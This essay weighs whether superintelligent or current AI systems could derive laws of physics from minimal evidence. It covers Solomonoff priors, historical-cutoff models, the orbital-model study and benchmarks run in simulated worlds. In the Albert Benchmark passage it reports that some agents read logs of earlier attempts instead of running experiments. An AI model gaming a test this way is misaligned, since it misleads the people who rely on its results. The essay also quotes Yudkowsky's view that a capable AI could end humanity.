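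titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first two or three frames. If the apple rotates slightly, for example, points near the middle of its image move more than points near the edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty. Better cameras don't necessarily help either: 400 megapixels are of little use with the lens cap on.

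In Newton's theory masses attract each other, but the video does not show this. titotal considers two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, between which the attraction is a few trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because the calculation does not divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A video of both apples would show them accelerating side by side and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against universal attraction.

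To explain the motion with Newton's theory, the reasoner has to assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. titotal thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against this, and that it is simpler to suppose that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that things just accelerate downwards. But a Solomonoff prior penalizes large round numbers only slightly, since a program can write 10 to the power of 25 almost as briefly as 10. The spaceship is a better objection because, as in Einstein's closed room, gravity and acceleration would look the same, so three frames give no reason to prefer a planet.

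titotal ends with a trick. The pictures of an apple and grass in the post were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. So a reasoner can't assume that a picture obeys the laws of the world it came from. A commenter replied that somebody must still have made the picture and chosen to show it, and that a reasoner could ask which universes contain beings who would do so. This keeps general relativity in play, but it asks a great deal more of the reasoner than studying a falling apple.

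Other replies argued about the prior. One commenter doubted that Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity. The commenter argued that Einstein's equations are short for anyone as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry, and that Lovelock's theorem leaves almost no choice among equations once the framework is in place. The commenter also distinguished a simple law from one that is easy to compute. A programmer simulating a falling apple would use constant acceleration, but that is no reason to think gravity works that way. titotal answered that general relativity seems natural to someone who already knows Maxwell's equations and special relativity, but a reasoner with three frames would know neither. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

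Several readers thought the picture contained more clues than titotal acknowledged. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, and a reasoner who worked out which simple laws permit life might favour quantum physics and relativity from the start. It might also use colours, shadows and drops of water to develop a theory of light, then special relativity and finally a theory of gravity, much as Einstein started from Maxwell's work. Such clues could raise the probability of general relativity, but nobody has calculated by how much, and a webcam would collect them poorly. It records three broad bands of colour instead of a full spectrum. Light also crosses a metre in a ten-millionth of the time between frames, so the video would look the same if light were infinitely fast.

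Another commenter pointed out that each hypothesis must also describe how the laws produce these particular pixels, including the camera, the planet and the apple. That description probably takes far more bits than the laws do. Since the prior penalises the total length, the reasoner might prefer stranger laws that are easier to connect to the picture. Differences in the length of that description could easily outweigh the few bits separating Newton's laws from Einstein's.

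### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this often matters little, because a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter is added. Measures of simplicity based on the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the interpreter. But for any string of data, however complicated, someone can design a computer on which a one-bit program outputs it. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming a "natural" computer, and acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous definition of one.

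With enough data, the choice of language stops affecting predictions. It still affects the odds between theories that predict the same data, so it matters a great deal for the apple. An interpreter of 1,000 bits could change the odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2 to the power of 1,000. Einstein's theory is shorter in a language with curved geometry built in than in one that has to define it. The disagreement between titotal and the commenter is largely about which language to use, and the mathematics of Solomonoff induction doesn't settle it. The statistician vae writes in *vae s shortform* that Yudkowsky thinks only "a downright embarrassing Universal Turing Machine" would seriously distort the prior, but that he concedes nobody can deduce a fully objective prior.

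vae also questions what it means to call the Bayesian reasoner ideal. Yudkowsky's argument is that no other way of updating has a higher expected score, but the reasoner calculates that expectation from its own prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the reasoner can do as well as possible by its own lights and still be far from the truth.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) adds that no theorem about the superiority of Bayesian reasoning covers a problem as complex as Einstein's. When the hypothesis space has infinitely many dimensions, some priors never lead to the truth, however much data arrives. Solomonoff induction avoids this if the true law is computable, because it gives every computable law some probability, and its predictions then converge to those of the true law. But convergence is a long-run property, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions after only three frames.

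### What the data determine and what anyone can compute

Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) objects to any use of the ideal as a guide to less capable minds, whether human or artificial. In the discussion of that essay, the ideal was compared to a model in which all animals are infinitely large, which would be little help in understanding real ones. The objection has force here because real reasoners have to find their hypotheses, whereas the ideal one starts with all of them.

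No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some of the candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. A computer can approach the right probabilities from below but cannot know how close it has come. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes Leonid Levin's method as an optimal way to approximate the ideal. The method runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. It is optimal only up to a constant factor, and for a program of 1,000 bits that factor has about 300 digits.

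Data can determine an answer that no feasible computation could find. Suppose someone encrypts an English message with a 128-bit key. English is so predictable that each 8-bit character contains only one or two bits of information. Each encrypted character gives an eavesdropper about 6 bits of evidence about the key, so a couple of dozen characters are usually enough to determine it. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could read the message immediately. A computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, unless somebody found a weakness in the cipher.

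Nobody designed the laws of physics to be hard to find, and physicists can reach them in stages. Newton's theory is wrong but predicts the planets very well, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher produces gibberish. Finding a theory of gravity may therefore be much easier than breaking the cipher. But computation still seems to have been a large part of the difficulty for Einstein, since he took almost three years to return to the nearly correct equations in his Zurich notebook.

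Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no real superintelligence will ever come close to using its sensory data with full efficiency. One commenter on his essay proposed giving a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball to see what it produces. The commenter expected nothing like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "some expensive experimental evidence", because an AI capable of passing the test would end humanity unless people had already worked out how to make it safe.

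## Can AI systems rediscover physics from little evidence?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the mental abilities that people have.

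A more formal version of this "Einstein Test" works for any great discovery. Experts choose a breakthrough and collect everything known before it and nothing later. They tell the system what problem scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The system can request experimental results, and the experts supply any that the instruments of the period could have produced. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to or better than the historical theory. Passing would not by itself show that the system used its evidence efficiently, but the number of results it requested would be a useful clue.

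A 1911 cutoff is fairly generous. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by then, so a model trained on the physics of the day would start with his most important idea. It would still have to find the right geometry and the field equations, a search in which Einstein lost more than two years to the Entwurf theory.

### Models that stop in the past

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, set an earlier cutoff. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned only from text written before 1900, so its training text also lacked special relativity and quantum theory. Hla gave it descriptions of key observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, a version of the closed room.

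*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by Nature, describes the results. One of the model's answers about the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its attempts failed, and it tended to imitate the wording of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. One good answer among many bad ones is weak evidence of insight, because a reader who already knows the right theory will pick it out. The elevator prompt also supplied the idea that Einstein had to come up with himself, and the model still couldn't use it.

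Talkie is a larger model of the same kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. General relativity was well known by then, so Hassabis's test would not work on Talkie, but researchers could test it on later discoveries such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. So far, Levine and his colleagues have given it a simpler test, in which they showed it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a small share of them, all with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

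Keeping later knowledge out proved difficult. An earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The best transcription software also sometimes inserts modern facts into the pages it transcribes. In a test on relativity, a single modern preface in the training data could spoil the result.

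Neither model's failures are much evidence of what the strongest systems could do. Nobody would expect a model of 3 or 13 billion parameters to derive general relativity, even if it were trained on modern text. Training on old text is a further handicap. Levine and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on modern web pages with the same amount of computation, and on average it did better than Talkie, even on questions that made sense in 1930. They attribute part of the gap to poor transcription of the old text. In their experiments, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones.

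They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less, so with present methods there may not be enough old text to train a system as strong as today's best. Those systems can't be used for the test either, because their training data contain general relativity. If one of them produced the field equations from the physics of 1911, nobody could tell whether it had derived them or remembered them.

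### Twenty billion numbers and no law

Researchers can avoid this problem by generating data from a known law and checking whether a model finds the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, producing 20 billion tokens, each a single coordinate. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

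To see whether the model had learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. In Newton's theory the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

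which doesn't contain the distance at all. A simple program given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the right law every time.

The model's formula was probably not wrong just because orbits reveal little about a planet's mass, since all bodies fall alike. Vafa and colleagues also gave the model two force values from each test system, and the formula was still wrong in a further experiment with two bodies of similar mass.

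The result is almost the opposite of what Yudkowsky imagined, because the model had an enormous amount of data and inferred very little from it. It could predict orbits without a force law by extending the curve of each orbit from earlier points. As with the falling apple, the choice between explanations that fit the data equally well depends on the prior. A neural network's design acts something like a prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

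Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed that design in three ways. They gave the model positions as continuous numbers, whereas the original divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. They added noise in training to keep small errors from building up. And they limited how far back the model could look. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When restricted to the immediate past, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to determine the next if they are close together in time.

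This supports Yudkowsky's view that general features of physical law can do what more data cannot, since none of the three changes refers to gravity. However, the researchers chose them already knowing which law they were looking for, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which features to rely on. Vafa was also careful about what the original failure meant, saying in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study tested whether AI had got from predictions to an understanding of the world "so far", not whether it could.

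### A dozen observations

The orbital model learned from scratch, whereas a large language model starts with a great deal of physics knowledge, so it is a better test of what a well-informed reasoner can infer from a few facts. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three such models 10 to 12 observations, in everyday language, from a world with different laws. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). One observation from that world is that a block moves at full speed as soon as someone starts to pull it.

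The models had to find rules that explained every observation, restate them precisely and use them to make numerical predictions. They were not allowed to use words such as "mass" or "gravity". Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every world five times.

| World | Main rule | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A steady push gives a steady speed | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | What a thing is made of determines its natural motion | 6 of 15 |
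| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 |

In the first two worlds, a pass also required a well-organized set of rules. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly arranged. The three models together got the physics right in 9 of the 15 attempts there. Gemini reverted to F = ma in four of its five attempts, although several observations plainly contradict it. In Bayesian terms, it gave too much weight to its prior. In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the amount with ordinary physics.

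GPT-5.5's success is impressive because a dozen sentences is very little evidence. But Zhang wrote those sentences knowing the answer, and all of them were relevant. Choosing a dozen relevant facts out of all of physics would be much harder. F = mv is also not entirely new to the models, because things pushed slowly through syrup behave in much the same way.

The Albert Benchmark, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), lets the AI choose what evidence to collect. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth and three to six instruments for measuring or changing things. Its system, Albert, runs a language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. Albert repeats this cycle for up to 24 hours before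 submitting a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world about cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores had risen sharply over about six months.

These scores somewhat overstate the systems' ability, because ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong rules, so a system could submit many guesses without lowering its score. ARIA also does not report how many experiments the systems ran, so the benchmark shows that a model can find hidden laws but not how little evidence it needs. Early runs also had a leakage problem, since some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. However, both tests used models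 available by June 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Did Einstein need a leap?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack something Einstein had. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out the consequences of a rule, induction generalizes a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising.

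Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein reached his axioms by abduction, which Zahavy calls a jump. Einstein did not have the data for induction, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything known about gravity and Mercury's orbit was the only anomaly. He could not have deduced his axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. In Zahavy's account, Einstein made the jump by imagining physical situations such as a fall. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the rest, but he considers such models "structurally incapable" of the jump itself and suggests connecting them to realistic simulations of the physical world.

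Yudkowsky would reject the first step. He thinks Einstein had plenty of data for induction, but that most of it concerned other laws, which taught him what kind of law to expect. Even the data on gravity were less scarce than they look. Zahavy notes that Loránd Eötvös had shown inertial and gravitational mass to be equal to about one part in a billion. A measurement that precise favours, by a factor of about a billion, a theory that requires the two to be equal over one that allows their ratio to be anything from 0 to 2. That is about 30 bits of evidence, more than the 27 in Yudkowsky's illustration. Those bits do not single out general relativity, because the Entwurf theory and Nordström's theory pass the same test. But they show that a few facts can provide a lot of evidence, so Zahavy cannot rule out induction just by pointing out how few there were.

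Zahavy is more convincing about where hypotheses come from. Solomonoff induction starts with every hypothesis, so it needs no jump to a new one, but Einstein had to think of treating gravity as a kind of acceleration before any evidence could favour it. The history fits this part of Zahavy's account better than Yudkowsky's. Einstein's idea about free fall put him on the right path, whereas copying the form of electromagnetism led him to the incorrect Entwurf equations. But the idea about free fall drew on experience of how bodies fall.

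That is far from proof that language models can't make such a jump. Machina Mirabilis was given the elevator idea and still failed, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have come up with the idea itself. GPT-5.5 repeatedly found a rule that contradicted the physics in its training data. And in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the orbital study, called this a real conceptual advance, 张 reports, but added that the model, unlike Einstein, had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. This overstates the difference, since Einstein took his geometry from Riemann.

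### Building theories from principles

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, also think that AI systems do not lack creativity. They cite the Erdős result and a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. They sort physics discoveries into three rough categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. General relativity belongs to the last, and as of July 2026 they knew of no AI discovery that did. The most prominent AI successes in science were moving away from this last category, from programs that look for equations to systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without offering a theory of them.

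Shalyt and colleagues think new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the Ouija board. They suggest that AI systems should learn to stick with unpopular ideas for a long time, as Einstein did. But Einstein also stuck with the mistaken Entwurf theory, so persistence helps only if the theorist can tell when to stop.

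Their more promising proposal deals with that by having a model put forward provisional principles, such as a symmetry, and use algebra software to derive what follows. When the results contradicted one another or the data, the model would revise the principles and try again. Such a system could have helped Einstein in 1913. By checking consequences quickly, it might have found the flaws in the Entwurf theory in days with no new evidence, though it would still have needed Mercury's orbit to reject Nordström's theory.

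Shalyt and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on worlds with hidden laws and also with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff. If systems passed both kinds of test and still found no comparable theory of the real world, that might be because the remaining theories are too complicated to guess from principles or too expensive to test.
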